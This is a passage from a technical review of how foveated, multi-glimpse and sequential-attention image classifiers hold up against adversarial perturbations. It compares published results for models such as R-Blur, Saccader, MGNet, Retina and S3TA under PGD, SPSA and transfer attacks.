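R-Blur, the method in that paper, is the most thoroughly tested foveation defence of this group. It blurs a colour copy and a grey copy of the noisy image according to each pixel's eccentricity, measured here as the larger of its horizontal and vertical distances from the fixation $(x_f, y_f)$, divided by the width $W$ of the visual field:

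$$e = \frac{\max(|x-x_f|,\,|y-y_f|)}{W}, \qquad \sigma = 0.05\,W\,\big(1-D(e)\big)$$

$D(e)$ is an estimate of human acuity at that eccentricity, and $\sigma$ is the width of the blur there, up to about 11 pixels. The colour and grey copies have separate acuity curves, $D_C$ and $D_R$. R-Blur combines the blurred copies into one image by weighting each pixel:

$$v = \frac{D_C\,v_{\text{colour}} + D_R\,v_{\text{grey}}}{D_C + D_R}$$

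Colour and sharpness therefore both fade with distance. In the tests, the region in focus is 48 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, or about 5% of the image's area.

The network trains on labelled photographs processed with R-Blur, none of which have been attacked. Each batch of 32 training images shares one random fixation. At test time, the model averages its class scores over five fixations chosen by DeepGaze-III, a network that predicts where people will look.

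*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* reports tests on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Ecoset (1.4 million images in 565 classes of everyday objects) and Ecoset-10, a ten-class subset. The attack was 25 steps of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own settings.

The main result is that R-Blur scored 12 to 25 percentage points higher than the unmodified ResNet on perturbed images, but the gain varies widely with the perturbation budget and the number of classes. At a budget of 0.008, or two brightness levels out of 255, the ResNet scored 0% on all four datasets, while R-Blur scored 57% on CIFAR-10, 44% on Ecoset-10, 6% on Ecoset and 2% on ImageNet. At a quarter of that budget, R-Blur scored 35% on ImageNet and the ResNet still scored 0%.

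The paper also compares R-Blur with two other biologically inspired front ends, R-Warp and VOneBlock. R-Warp is the paper's name for the retinal sampling of Reddy and colleagues. VOneBlock imitates the first stage of the visual cortex and also adds noise. The ImageNet results below include a network trained on attacked images. "Corrupted" means ordinary damage such as fog, motion blur or compression.

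| Model | Clean | Attacked | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified ResNet | 70.3% | 0.1% | 33.6% |
| R-Warp | 67.7% | 2.2% | 32.5% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 11.9% | 35.8% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Trained on attacked images | 61.3% | 43.5% | 34.2% |

R-Blur is the most robust of the biologically inspired models, but it loses ten points of accuracy on clean images. Training on attacked images lowers clean accuracy by about as much and protects far better against attacks, though less well against ordinary corruption.

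R-Warp's 2.2% is low for a mechanism that did well in its developers' tests. The stronger attack may explain some of the difference, although Reddy and colleagues found that extra PGD steps hardly changed their gain. The number of classes may also matter, since they ran most of their experiments on only ten, and R-Blur's scores also fall steeply as the number of classes grows.

R-Blur's designers checked that their attack could find usable gradients. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes black-box ones, lowered accuracy by at most three more percentage points. Averaging ten gradients per step, as in expectation over transformation, made no difference. When they computed gradients as though R-Blur were absent, accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 0.004 rose from about 19% to 52%, so this weaker attack would have made the defence look far better, as happened with the retinal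 model.

### The certificate

For some images, R-Blur also has a guarantee that doesn't depend on any particular attack. It comes from randomised smoothing, in which the classifier labels 100,000 copies of an image, each with different random noise, and the most common label becomes the prediction. That label's share of the copies gives a radius within which, with at least 99.9% confidence, no perturbation can change the prediction. The radius is measured in the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.

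R-Blur's designers computed certified radii for 200 images from ImageNet and Ecoset and compared the model with a ResNet trained on noisy but unblurred images. When the voting noise was as strong as the training noise, the ResNet did slightly better. When the voting noise was twice as strong, R-Blur led by more than ten points at a radius of about 1.0 on ImageNet. An R-Blur model trained without noise still kept more than half the certified accuracy of the full version, so the blur and the loss of colour also contribute to robustness.

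The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, not to a single run of R-Blur. It covers only models with preset fixations, either one at the centre or five at the centre and corners. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, so recomputing the fixations for every noisy copy would have allowed the guarantee to cover models that use DeepGaze-III to choose them.

### Lost detail, noisy training and averaging

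R-Blur combines several changes. Its designers removed them one at a time in tests on Ecoset-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.008, and also trained networks with simpler, uniform changes.

| Version | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Blur | 89% | 44% |
| Preset fixations instead of DeepGaze-III | 88% | 45% |
| No loss of colour | 89% | 43% |
| One central fixation | 88% | 34% |
| No blur | 87% | 17% |
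| No noise | 90% | 11% |
| Uniform blur and noise | 85% | 36% |
| Noise only | 91% | 30% |
| Uniform blur only | 88% | 5% |

Losing detail alone helps little, since uniform blur raises robust accuracy only from 0% to 5%. Noise alone raises it to 30%. The designers drew the test noise once and reused it for every image, so the attacker faced no randomness. Most of the gain from noise therefore probably comes from training on noisy images.

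The same is true on ImageNet, at least for small perturbations. At a budget of 0.002, a network trained only with noise scored 34% and R-Blur scored 35%. The blur made a clearer difference at 0.004, where the noise-only network scored 10% and R-Blur scored 18%.

Averaging over five fixations adds another ten points on Ecoset-10, but it can't help with uniform blur, because a uniformly blurred image looks the same wherever the fixation is. The fair comparison is therefore with R-Blur at one central fixation, which scored 34%, slightly below the 36% for uniform blur and noise. With a single view, concentrating the sharpness at one point brought no extra robustness. It did preserve three points of clean accuracy, and with several fixations it gave the model different views to average.

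The effects of the components don't simply add up, so the table indicates which changes matter but doesn't divide the 44 points among them. Noise alone did better than R-Blur without its blur (30% against 17%), even though the latter also included noise.

### The attacks could not move the fixations

R-Blur's fixations come from a network that responds to the image, so an attacker could in principle target them. An appendix to *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* explains that the designers computed each sequence of fixations on the unattacked image and did not update it during or after the attack. The reported robust accuracy therefore measures recognition with fixations that the attack could not change. A deployed model would have only the attacked image, so its fixations could shift.

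A designer could remove this weakness by using five fixed fixation points, which an attacker can't redirect as they could those chosen by a learned glimpse policy. On Ecoset-10, preset fixations did as well as predicted ones (45% and 44%), and on one graphics card they let the model process 111 images per second instead of 29.

Better fixation points could still improve R-Blur's clean accuracy. In the test with a grid of 49 fixation points, choosing the best one for each image raised clean accuracy by about 5 percentage points on Ecoset-10, 11 on Ecoset and 10 on ImageNet, which removed most or all of R-Blur's deficit against the unmodified ResNet. These gains are upper limits, because the test counted an image as correct if any of the 49 fixation points gave the right label.

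With so many attempts, luck can inflate the score. A model that guessed at random among ten classes, independently at each point, would be right at least once on 99% of images. R-Blur's predictions at neighbouring points are surely related, so luck inflates its score much less than this example suggests. But the ResNet had only one attempt per image, so its score got no such boost.

The test on attacked images used a separate perturbation for each fixation point, with a budget of 0.004. This favours the attacker, who would normally have to fool the model at every fixation with a single image. However, the defender had the benefit of the true label.

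The model labelled some of the example images correctly from only a few of the 49 fixation points, and those points were not always at the centre or in the corners. An attacker who could shift the fixation on images like these could cause a wrong label without corrupting recognition.

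## Do several glimpses make a model harder to fool?

The attacks on R-Blur did not move its fixations. The models in this section, however, choose each fixation while processing the attacked image, so a perturbation can move their glimpses as well as disrupt recognition. In published tests, Saccader was about as easy to fool as an ordinary network, while studies of several other models report gains in robustness, some of them large.

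### Six plain crops gave no protection

Saccader classifies a photograph from six of its 361 possible 77-pixel windows. A convolutional network computes features for all of them, and an attention network scores the locations. The model picks the highest-scoring location, masks it so that it can't be picked again, and repeats until it has six. It then averages the class scores from those six windows. The same image always gets the same glimpses at test time because no step is random.

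A policy learns little from a right-or-wrong reward while most of its answers are wrong, so before using REINFORCE, Elsayed and colleagues trained the policy to rank locations by the highest score any class received there. With a stronger classifier and larger images, the finished model reached 75% accuracy on ImageNet, although its classifier received only 29% of each image.

The robustness test used 3,906 ImageNet images and limited perturbations to 2/255. PGD ran for up to 300 steps, and SPSA used up to 819,200 trial inputs per image. The test applied the same attacks to three other networks: an ordinary ResNet; a version of Ba and colleagues' recurrent model whose classifier also works from 77-pixel crops; and a BagNet, which averages the class scores of all 361 windows and so needs no glimpse policy.

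| Model | Clean | After PGD | After SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saccader | 70.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ba and colleagues' model, adapted | 66.6% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| BagNet | 72.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| ResNet | 76.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

At least one of the two attacks pushed every model below 1% accuracy. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that hard attention by itself gives no meaningful robustness. They also observed that a crop with no gradient does not stop an attacker and may make it harder to train the model on attacked images.

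The PGD attack used gradients from the classification network only, so it wasn't optimized to move the glimpses. Corrupting recognition was enough to reduce Saccader's accuracy to 0.2%. SPSA compares the outputs of whole runs, so it can also exploit changes in where the model glimpses. But so few images were still classified correctly under either attack that the comparison can't show how much moving the glimpses would strengthen an attack.

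The test used only one budget, 2/255, which cut the ResNet's accuracy to zero and Saccader's to nearly zero. An advantage at smaller budgets would have gone unnoticed, and Reddy and colleagues found that their foveated models did better only at small budgets.

### When extra glimpses cost the attacker something

The $1/\sqrt{K}$ estimate for unpredictable crops assumed that unrelated pixel patterns harm each crop. A more general version helps to explain why six glimpses can be as easy to fool as one. Suppose a model averages the scores from $T$ glimpses, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of glimpse $t$'s score for the correct class, taken over all the pixels of the image. A sign perturbation with budget $\epsilon$ then lowers the average score by

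$$D \approx \epsilon\,\Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big\|_1$$

where the bars mean the sum of absolute values over all pixels.

If the glimpses cover separate parts of the image, each pixel appears in only one $g_t$, so nothing cancels. $D$ then equals the average damage the attacker could do to each glimpse alone, and the extra glimpses don't hinder the attack. The terms partly cancel only if the glimpses draw on the same pixels but have unrelated gradients. In that case the earlier estimate applies, with $T$ in place of $K$.

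Saccader's windows overlap. In the high-resolution version, six windows cover 29% of the image, but they would cover 70% if they were separate. A convolutional network responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern falls in the crop, so the same pixel changes are probably harmful in overlapping crops. When a foveated model moves its fixation, the object's scale and sharpness also change, which should make the gradients from different glimpses less similar.

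The estimate also applies to a model that picks its fixations at random, if the average covers all the fixations it might pick. Without expectation over transformation, an attack on such a model partly optimises for glimpses the model may never take again.

### Random fixations and log-polar glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues left open whether random fixations would help. RAM-LPM, Kiritani and Ono's log-polar model, uses random fixations. It starts at a random point near the centre of the image, then draws each later fixation at random around the location given by its "where" pathway. When the model averaged 20 runs of ten glimpses each, it reached 64.8% on ImageNet. The attack tests used a single run of ten glimpses.

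Kiritani and Ono copied the attack settings from the Saccader test, including the budget of 2/255, but used a smaller PGD step. They prepared the images in two ways, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels or at their original size, and attacked only those that the model had classified correctly.

| Attack and image size | Correct before | Broken by the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 224 pixels | 498 of 1,000 | 436 (88%) | 6.2% |
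| PGD, original size | 559 of 1,000 | 269 (48%) | 29.0% |
| SPSA, 224 pixels | 156 of 300 | 55 (35%) | 33.7% |
| SPSA, original size | 176 of 300 | 17 (10%) | 53.0% |

The paper's title describes the model as robust against adversarial attacks, but PGD fooled it on seven of eight images at 224 pixels. The evidence for robustness comes from the results with SPSA and with larger images.

Kiritani and Ono did not attack an ordinary network for comparison. The closest comparison is the ResNet in the Saccader test, which kept 0.0% accuracy at the same budget on images of 224 pixels, so 6.2% is a small gain. The Saccader test has no result to compare with the 29.0% at original size, which could reflect the larger images as much as the model.

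The difference between image sizes may arise because the model takes the same number of samples from an image of any size. In a larger image, the sample points can lie further apart in pixels, so a slightly different fixation picks up different pixels. A perturbation fitted to one random path would then lose more of its effect on the next path.

The random paths also make the counts hard to interpret. Kiritani and Ono do not report averaging gradients over several paths, so a better attack would probably have broken more images. But averaging many runs raised clean accuracy, so single runs sometimes go wrong by chance, and a few of the images counted as broken may have failed for that reason.

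The PGD gradients came only from the "what" pathway, so these counts don't measure the extra damage that attacking the fixations could do.

### Crops that gradients can pass through

Tan, Dong and Ma (2021), in *Multi-Glimpse Network*, trained their whole model, MGNet, by ordinary backpropagation, without REINFORCE. Cropping is usually an obstacle to this, but MGNet cuts out each region by smooth interpolation, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the region's position and size.

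MGNet first shrinks the whole image from 224 by 224 pixels to 96 by 96. It then chooses three square regions, each between a fifth and a half of the image's width, and resamples each to the same size. An attention module combines the features of all the glimpses so far, and the network uses the result to predict the label and the next region.

The baseline applied the same backbone network once to the full image, and Tan and colleagues trained both models on 100 classes of ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 backbone, MGNet scored 84.2% on clean images and the baseline 82.6%, with MGNet using 77% as much computation. They then attacked both models with PGD, using a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255.

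After four steps, the baseline's accuracy had fallen to 7.6% and MGNet's to 44.2%. Four steps of this size are just enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget, provided every step goes in the same direction. Longer attacks reduced MGNet to 10.9% after 300 steps and the baseline to 1.0% after 20, leaving a real gap of about ten points, down from 37.

Tan and colleagues suspect that the gain comes from combining several views, as an ensemble of networks does. Low resolution may also contribute. They tested the models on images damaged by noise, blur, weather or compression, where the ResNet-50 baseline averaged 53.2%. MGNet scored 55.0% with only the shrunken overview and 57.4% when it added one chosen region. The overview alone therefore accounted for more than two-fifths of the gain over the baseline. Nobody has measured how much of the gain under PGD comes from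 the overview alone.

PGD could have moved MGNet's glimpses, because the gradient passes through the crop, but this part of the gradient may have had little influence on the attack. The gradients in the part of the network that chooses regions tended to explode during training, so Tan and colleagues multiplied them by 0.01 for the ResNet-50 version. This leaves the model's predictions unchanged but shrinks any gradient that flows back through the choice of region.

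If the attack ran on the network in that form, the part of the gradient that would move a glimpse was scaled down to a hundredth of its true size. PGD uses only the sign of the total gradient at each pixel, so the recognition part would have determined whether nearly every pixel's value went up or down. An attacker could restore the full gradient by deleting the scaling factor.

### Foveating after the first layers

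*FoveaTer* (Jonnalagadda, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies foveation inside the network. Six convolutional layers turn the full image into a 14 by 14 grid of feature vectors. The model keeps the nine vectors around the fixation and averages the rest in blocks of 5 by 5 or 7 by 7, which leaves 22 vectors for the transformer layers. It also keeps the unaveraged vectors from earlier fixations.

The policy reuses the transformer's attention weights. At each step, the model halves the existing values in a running map, adds the latest weights, subtracts a large penalty at places it has already visited, and moves to the highest remaining point. With five fixations starting from the centre, it reached 76.3% on ImageNet, compared with 81.9% for a baseline with the same architecture but no foveation.

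Jonnalagadda and colleagues attacked both models with ten steps of PGD, with a step size of one fifth of the perturbation budget. The foveated model outperforms the baseline throughout their plotted curves. They also report an advantage for a version with rings of pooling regions modelled on the visual cortex.

The comparison can't separate the effect of several fixations from that of lost detail. Jonnalagadda and colleagues built a version that averages all the features evenly in 5 by 5 blocks, and it scored 70.9% on clean images, but they compared FoveaTer's robustness only with that of the full-resolution baseline. The attack was also short, at ten steps. MGNet's score fell by three-quarters between four steps and 300, so FoveaTer's lead could also shrink under a longer attack.

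The attack could not directly steer the fixations. The model fixates on the highest point of a map, so small changes to the pixels leave the location unchanged until another point becomes higher and the fixation jumps there. Backpropagation therefore treats each fixation as fixed, although the perturbation could still shift one by accident.

### Recovering with more glances

*Human Eyes–Inspired Recurrent Neural Networks Are More Robust Against Adversarial Noises* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most careful test of changing fixations. Its three models differ only in how they sample the image, which isolates the effect of sampling.

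Crop-S, Crop-D and Retina all begin with a low-resolution view of the whole image. A network turns this view into a map of promising locations, lowers the values near places already visited (inhibition of return), and draws the next fixation at random from what remains. A second network receives a 64 by 64 sample from around the fixation and adds it to a recurrent memory. Crop-S takes one plain crop, Crop-D takes two nested crops at different resolutions, and Retina blurs the periphery, then samples densely near the fixation and sparsely further out.

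Retina's sampling follows a curve. A sample that lies $\rho$ steps from the centre of the 64 by 64 grid comes from a point at distance $e$ from the fixation:

$$e = \frac{N \sinh(2b\rho/N)}{2\sinh(bn/N)}$$

Here $N$ is the width of the image, $n$ is the width of the grid, and $b$ controls how uneven the sampling is. With $N = 224$, $n = 64$ and $b = 12$ (the value used in the tests), neighbouring samples lie about 0.8 pixels apart at the fixation and 12 pixels apart at the edge. An even grid would space them 3.5 pixels apart everywhere.

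Choi and colleagues trained on 100 classes of ImageNet and attacked 1,000 images with 100 steps of PGD. The attack covered 12 glimpses. They added noise to the fixations to imitate the randomness of eye movements, and averaged the gradient over 40 random draws at every step so that the noise wouldn't weaken the attack. Their baselines were a feedforward network and S3TA, a soft-attention model, neither trained on attacked images. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. A budget of 0.002 is half a brightness level out of 255, and 0.007 is just under two.

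| Model | Clean accuracy | Any wrong label, 0.002 | Any wrong label, 0.007 | Attacker's class, 0.007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 76.6% | 28.2% | 78.8% | 31.7% |
| Crop-D | 81.2% | 49.2% | 96.1% | 85.1% |
| Crop-S | 75.5% | 65.1% | 97.8% | 88.6% |
| S3TA | 82.3% | 94.4% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Feedforward | 80.8% | 91.5% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Retina is clearly the hardest to fool, especially when the attacker aims for a particular wrong class. At the smallest attack budget, even plain crops beat the feedforward network by 26 points. At a budget of 0.007, their lead was only two points, which fits the Saccader result at a similar budget. But when the attacker chose the wrong class, a feedforward network trained on attacked images did better than any of them.

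Retina looks much harder to fool under SPSA. At 0.007, the attack succeeded on only 5.7% of images against Retina, but on every image against the feedforward network. SPSA was also far weaker than PGD against RAM-LPM. The two attacks were equally effective against Saccader, whose fixations are not random. Random fixations probably explain the difference, because SPSA works by comparing outputs for slightly different images. If the fixations also change between runs, some of the difference in outputs comes from the fixations rather than the pixels.

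Choi and colleagues claim that a model can correct its mistakes by taking more glimpses. They computed perturbations that pushed the models towards the attacker's class over 12 glimpses, then let the models continue to 24. The Retina model predicted the attacker's class less and less often, both during the first 12 glimpses and after them. For every other model, the attack's success rate stayed level or rose.

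After the twelfth glimpse, the model was using fixations that the attack had not covered. An attacker who expected 24 glimpses could cover them all with about twice the computation. Choi and colleagues accept this limit, and say that the model can recover if the attacker doesn't know its later fixations. The decline in how often the model gave the attacker's class during the first 12 glimpses is better evidence, since the attack had covered those. But a model that stops giving that class may have switched to another wrong one.

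A further experiment suggests why Retina behaves differently. Choi and colleagues computed a perturbation for one fixation on the object, then cleared the model's memory and tried every point of a 32 by 32 grid as a new fixation. In all three models, fixations near the attacked one still pushed the prediction towards the attacker's class, but the affected area was smallest for Retina. When they recomputed the perturbation to cover a second fixation in the lower left corner, the affected area around the first fixation shrank in Retina but not in the crop models.

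The estimate for $D$ predicts this cancellation. Shifting a plain crop slightly just moves the pattern the network receives, whereas shifting Retina's fixation changes the object's shape and resolution. Pixel changes that harm one view may therefore not harm the next, and a perturbation that has to work on both is weaker against each. The evidence here is a few example images, but it agrees with the success rates in the table.

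Choosing fixations well doesn't seem to add to this protection. Choi and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between learned, random and predefined fixations, although they don't give the figures. But robustness fell when they removed inhibition of return, because the model then kept looking at the same place.

### Perturbations borrowed from another network

*On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* tests two models, GFNet and FALcon, against transfer attacks. The attacker knows nothing about glimpses and computes each perturbation on an ordinary network that processes the full image.

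GFNet begins with a copy of the image shrunk to 96 by 96 pixels. A patch-proposal network then picks the centre of a 96 by 96 crop at full resolution, and picks later crops the same way. The model can normally stop once it is confident, but it had to use every step in the test. FALcon starts from a grid of preset fixations, 20 in the paper's illustration. From each one, a localising network either expands a box around a possible object or moves on, and a ResNet-50 classifies the region inside the most confident box.

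The test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and four PGD-family attacks, each with ten steps and a budget of 8/255. On clean images, the plain ResNet-50, GFNet and FALcon scored between 73% and 76%, while a ResNet-50 trained on attacked images scored 48%. The table shows average accuracy over the four attacks, with the range in brackets.

| Model under attack | Computed on a ResNet-34 | Computed on a ResNet-50 |
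|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 24% (12–32%) | 0% |
| FALcon | 39% (29–50%) | 24% (12–38%) |
| GFNet | 49% (41–58%) | 42% (32–52%) |
| ResNet-50 trained on attacked images | 47% (47–48%) | 47% (47–48%) |

The zeros for the plain ResNet-50 come from an ordinary white-box attack, because the attacker computed those perturbations on the same network. GFNet and FALcon faced a transfer attack, with perturbations made for a different model. The fair comparison is in the ResNet-34 column, where every model faces a transfer attack. GFNet's accuracy there is about twice that of the plain ResNet-50, and FALcon's is about 1.7 times.

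Several differences other than glimpses could explain this lead. Shrinking an image to 96 pixels removes part of any fine pattern, so GFNet's first glance is partly protected before the model chooses a fixation. GFNet's networks were also trained on 96-pixel inputs, while the plain ResNet-50 and the ResNet-34 both take full-sized images, and perturbations may transfer better between networks with similar inputs. The paper itself lists low-resolution learning as one source of robustness. A plain network trained on 96-pixel images would be a better baseline.

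FALcon's classifier wasn't trained on low-resolution images, so that explanation fits it less well. Its score in the ResNet-50 column may instead be due to an effect Luo and colleagues found, that cropping an image after the attack disrupts the perturbation. FALcon classifies with a ResNet-50, perhaps with the same weights as the attacker's. If so, the localising network protected about a quarter of the images just by cropping them in a way the attacker hadn't prepared for.

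FALcon's answer can also depend on where it starts. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* shows an image with a visible adversarial sticker that FALcon labels incorrectly from one starting fixation and correctly from another. The paper treats this variation as a source of robustness, since the noise affects only some fixations.

But FALcon reports only the label for its most confident region instead of taking a vote across fixations, so a correct answer from any other fixation is lost. An attacker who could make the wrong region look more like an object would benefit from the same variety of fixations. The transfer attacks didn't target region selection, because they were computed on networks with no localising stage.

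### Why the results disagree

Most of the white-box results are easier to compare as the share of initially correct images that PGD made the model misclassify. For Saccader, MGNet, and Ba and colleagues' model, this share is calculated from accuracy before and after the attack. The table uses the longest attack on each model and gives the budget in brightness levels out of 255.

| Model | What the classifier receives | Classes | Budget | Broken |
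|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saccader | Plain crops | 1,000 | 2 | 99.7% |
| Ba and colleagues' model, adapted | Plain crops | 1,000 | 2 | 98.6% |
| Crop-S | Plain crops | 100 | 1.8 | 97.8% |
| Crop-D | Two nested crops | 100 | 1.8 | 96.1% |
| RAM-LPM, 224 pixels | Log-polar samples | 1,000 | 2 | 87.6% |
| MGNet | Overview and resized regions | 100 | 4 | 87.1% |
| Retina | Foveated samples | 100 | 1.8 | 78.8% |

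All these models take several glimpses, so the number of glimpses can't explain the differences. How they sample the image explains more. PGD fooled models that classify from plain crops on nearly every image, and models that vary the resolution or scale on somewhat fewer. The clearest evidence is the gap between Crop-S and Retina, because they share a policy, a training set and an attack. The other comparisons are less certain, because RAM-LPM may have been tested with a weaker attack and MGNet was tested with twice the budget.

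Most of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in the attacks. A glimpse model can appear several times as robust as an ordinary one when the attack is SPSA, four steps of PGD, or a perturbation taken from another network. But even Retina fails on about four images in five under a long white-box attack with a perturbation of around two brightness levels.

These tests show little about the choice of fixations, partly because a bad fixation seldom causes an error on ImageNet. To find images where the choice matters, Jonnalagadda and colleagues ran FoveaTer on each image once from each of 144 possible fixations. They excluded images that it classified correctly from more than 18 fixations or from none, which left about 8% of the images. On these, the model's own fixations did about 63% better than random ones.

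Choi and colleagues found no difference between learned and random fixations, and they give the same reason. When one large object fills most of the picture, almost any glimpse lands on it. In the formula for accuracy, $f$ then stays close to 1 whatever the policy does, so the result under attack depends almost entirely on $a$. They also trained their models on MS-COCO, whose images contain several smaller objects, and Retina recognised those objects better than Crop-S, Crop-D or the feedforward network. But they ran the attacks only on ImageNet, because most attack methods assume that an image has a single label.

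## Can an attack pull attention away from the target?

Most of the attacks described so far either did not account for the choice of fixation or had only a weakened gradient to it. In S3TA, the soft-attention model that Choi and colleagues used as a baseline, every step from the pixels to the attention to the label is differentiable, so ordinary PGD can move the attention whenever that makes the attacker's class more likely. Daniel Zoran and colleagues at DeepMind, who introduced the model in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, found that it resisted strong attacks better than ordinary networks did, but that a successful attack could draw some of its attention into the background.

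### A loop of queries and answers

A ResNet-152 first processes the whole photograph once. Zoran and colleagues changed it to output a 28 by 28 grid of features instead of the usual 7 by 7, so that attention can pick out smaller areas. At each of the 784 positions, the model splits the features into a key (32 numbers that determine how much the position matters) and a value (2,016 numbers that carry the content). It attaches a location code to both, because the averaging that follows would otherwise lose where each feature came from.

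The memory is an LSTM, a standard recurrent network. At step $t$, a small network turns the previous state $s_{t-1}$ into a query $q_t$, and the model computes

$$e_i = q_t\cdot k_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}, \qquad a_t = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad s_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

The score $e_i$ is high where the key $k_i$ matches the query. The weights $w_i$ form the attention map, and the answer $a_t$ is the average of the values $v_i$, weighted by $w_i$. The model has four heads, each of which runs one query with its own attention map at each step. The first queries come from a learned starting state, so they are the same for every image, but later ones depend on earlier answers. After the last step, a classifier computes the label from the state. The number after the model's name is the number of steps, so S3TA-16 takes sixteen.

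S3TA uses soft attention, so all 784 positions keep some weight, and the ResNet processes every pixel before the attention acts. The model takes in as much of a perturbation as an ordinary network does, so its robustness is not evidence that processing less of an image protects a model. The attention is still a bottleneck, because one map scales all 2,016 value channels. If a head's attention moves to the background, every channel in its answer takes its content from there.

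### Robustness on top of adversarial training

Zoran and colleagues used adversarial training for all the models they compared. At each training step, PGD computes a perturbation against the current network, and the network learns to label the perturbed image correctly. The budget was 16/255, eight times that in the Saccader test. Models trained against 30 PGD steps instead of 10 became more robust but lost accuracy on clean images.

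In the main ImageNet test, the attacker used 1,000 steps of PGD to try to make the model assign each image a randomly chosen class. DENOISE, the strongest earlier defence, is a convolutional network with added layers that filter noise out of its features.

| Model | PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gave the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10 | 70.7% | 29.5% | 55.8% |
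| S3TA-2 | 10 | 72.3% | 34.0% | 50.4% |
| S3TA-4 | 10 | 72.5% | 38.0% | 47.5% |
| S3TA-16 | 10 | 72.5% | 38.7% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 30 | 63.6% | 36.2% | 41.4% |
| DENOISE | 30 | 66.0% | 43.4% | 32.5% |
| S3TA-16 | 30 | 64.6% | 46.1% | 24.9% |

Zoran and colleagues describe a "computational race" in which a model with more attention steps can withstand an attack with more PGD steps. With the weaker training, S3TA-16 scored 38.7% against 1,000 PGD steps, while the ResNet scored 36.9% against 100. But with only four attention steps, the model already scored 8.5 points higher than the ResNet, and the next twelve steps added less than one point. Some of the gain may also come from the finer grid, since the comparison doesn't include a ResNet with a 28 by 28 grid and no attention.

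With the stronger training, S3TA-16 avoids the attacker's class 7.6 points more often than DENOISE but gives the right label only 2.7 points more often. The gap between these two leads comes from images that S3TA-16 assigned to a wrong class other than the attacker's.

Adversarial training matters more than attention for resisting attacks. In Choi and colleagues' tests, an S3TA model that had not trained on attacked images was about as easy to fool as a feedforward network. Attention did make adversarial training more effective.

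An untargeted attack is harder to resist because any wrong label counts as success, and ImageNet has many similar classes, such as breeds of dog. After 200 steps at 16/255, the S3TA-16 model with the stronger training kept only 9.8% accuracy, compared with 7.5% for DENOISE and 6.3% for the ResNet. At 4/255, S3TA-16 kept 46.8% and the ResNet 39.7%. LLR, a network trained to keep its loss nearly linear around each image, kept 47.0%, about the same as S3TA-16.

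### Were the attacks strong enough?

A model can appear robust because its gradients are useless to an attacker. If so, an attack that needs no gradients should succeed where PGD fails. Zoran and colleagues ran one such attack, SPSA, on 1,000 images. It produced the attacker's class on only 1.9% of them for S3TA-16, but also on only 2.2% for the ResNet, where PGD had succeeded on 41%. Since SPSA missed so many known weaknesses, it would probably miss hidden ones too, so this check can't rule much out. Plots of the loss around an image were smooth for S3TA-4 and S3TA-16, which is somewhat better evidence that the gradients were usable.

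Replacing standard PGD with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each pixel's step, made the attack much stronger. With 250 steps of either method, the switch lowered accuracy from 46.7% to 36.8% for S3TA-16, from 44.2% to 33.0% for DENOISE and from 37.6% to 26.4% for the ResNet. The PGD figures were therefore roughly 10 or 11 points too high for all three models, although their order stayed the same. Restarting PGD from 100 random points lowered S3TA-16's accuracy by only about one point. Zoran and colleagues doubt that PGD is the best attack for sequential models.

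### The bloodhound in the branches

To find out how the successful attacks worked, Zoran and colleagues plotted the attention maps for a photograph that PGD had altered to make S3TA-16 answer "bloodhound". Some attention heads stayed on the main object throughout the sixteen steps, but others moved to a group of branches in the background. The altered branches look slightly like a bloodhound, though a person would hardly notice without looking closely.

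The attack's loss depended only on the probability of the label "bloodhound". It did not explicitly reward moving the attention, but drawing attention heads to the branches lowered it. The lure both attracted attention and depicted the attacker's class. In the earlier formula for accuracy, a lure like this lowers $f$, the chance of landing on the target, and pushes $b$, the accuracy after a miss, towards zero.

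Other attacks on S3TA produced recognisable objects. An attack on a photograph of a wallet, with "beaver" as the attacker's class, produced a clear beaver's head. The same attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-152 produced no visible structure. In another image, a camel's head appeared in the bark of a tree. These objects formed mostly where the image already had features that the attack could reshape, and many attacked images contained no such objects. They were more common halfway through training than at the end.

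Zoran and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism itself encourages such structures. Each answer averages features from large parts of the image, and the attention maps change from step to step, so the gradient reaches many places where a lure could form.

The paper reports that attacks often attract attention away from the main object, but it illustrates only one case and doesn't count how often this happens. The illustration shows attention maps only for the altered photograph, so a reader can't check whether some heads would have attended to the branches without the attack. Zoran and colleagues also didn't test whether the model would still have answered "bloodhound" if every head had been kept on the object. The example shows that PGD can create a distractor without being designed to, but not how many of S3TA's errors come from distraction.

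### Why ordinary attacks mostly leave attention alone

Differentiating an answer with respect to the pixels gives the soft-attention version of the two routes to an error:

$$\nabla a = \sum_i w_i\,\nabla v_i \;+\; \sum_i v_i\,\nabla w_i$$

The first sum covers changes to the content at each position, and the second covers changes to how much each position counts, which is what moves attention. PGD on a soft model can use both, but *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) found that the second is usually tiny in trained vision transformers. These models cut the image into squares and turn each into a vector called a token. Each token has a query, which the model compares with the keys of all the tokens.

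On a sample photograph, the median size of the attention part was 3% to 7% of the content part in the first six layers of five transformers. PGD therefore treats the attention weights as almost constant.

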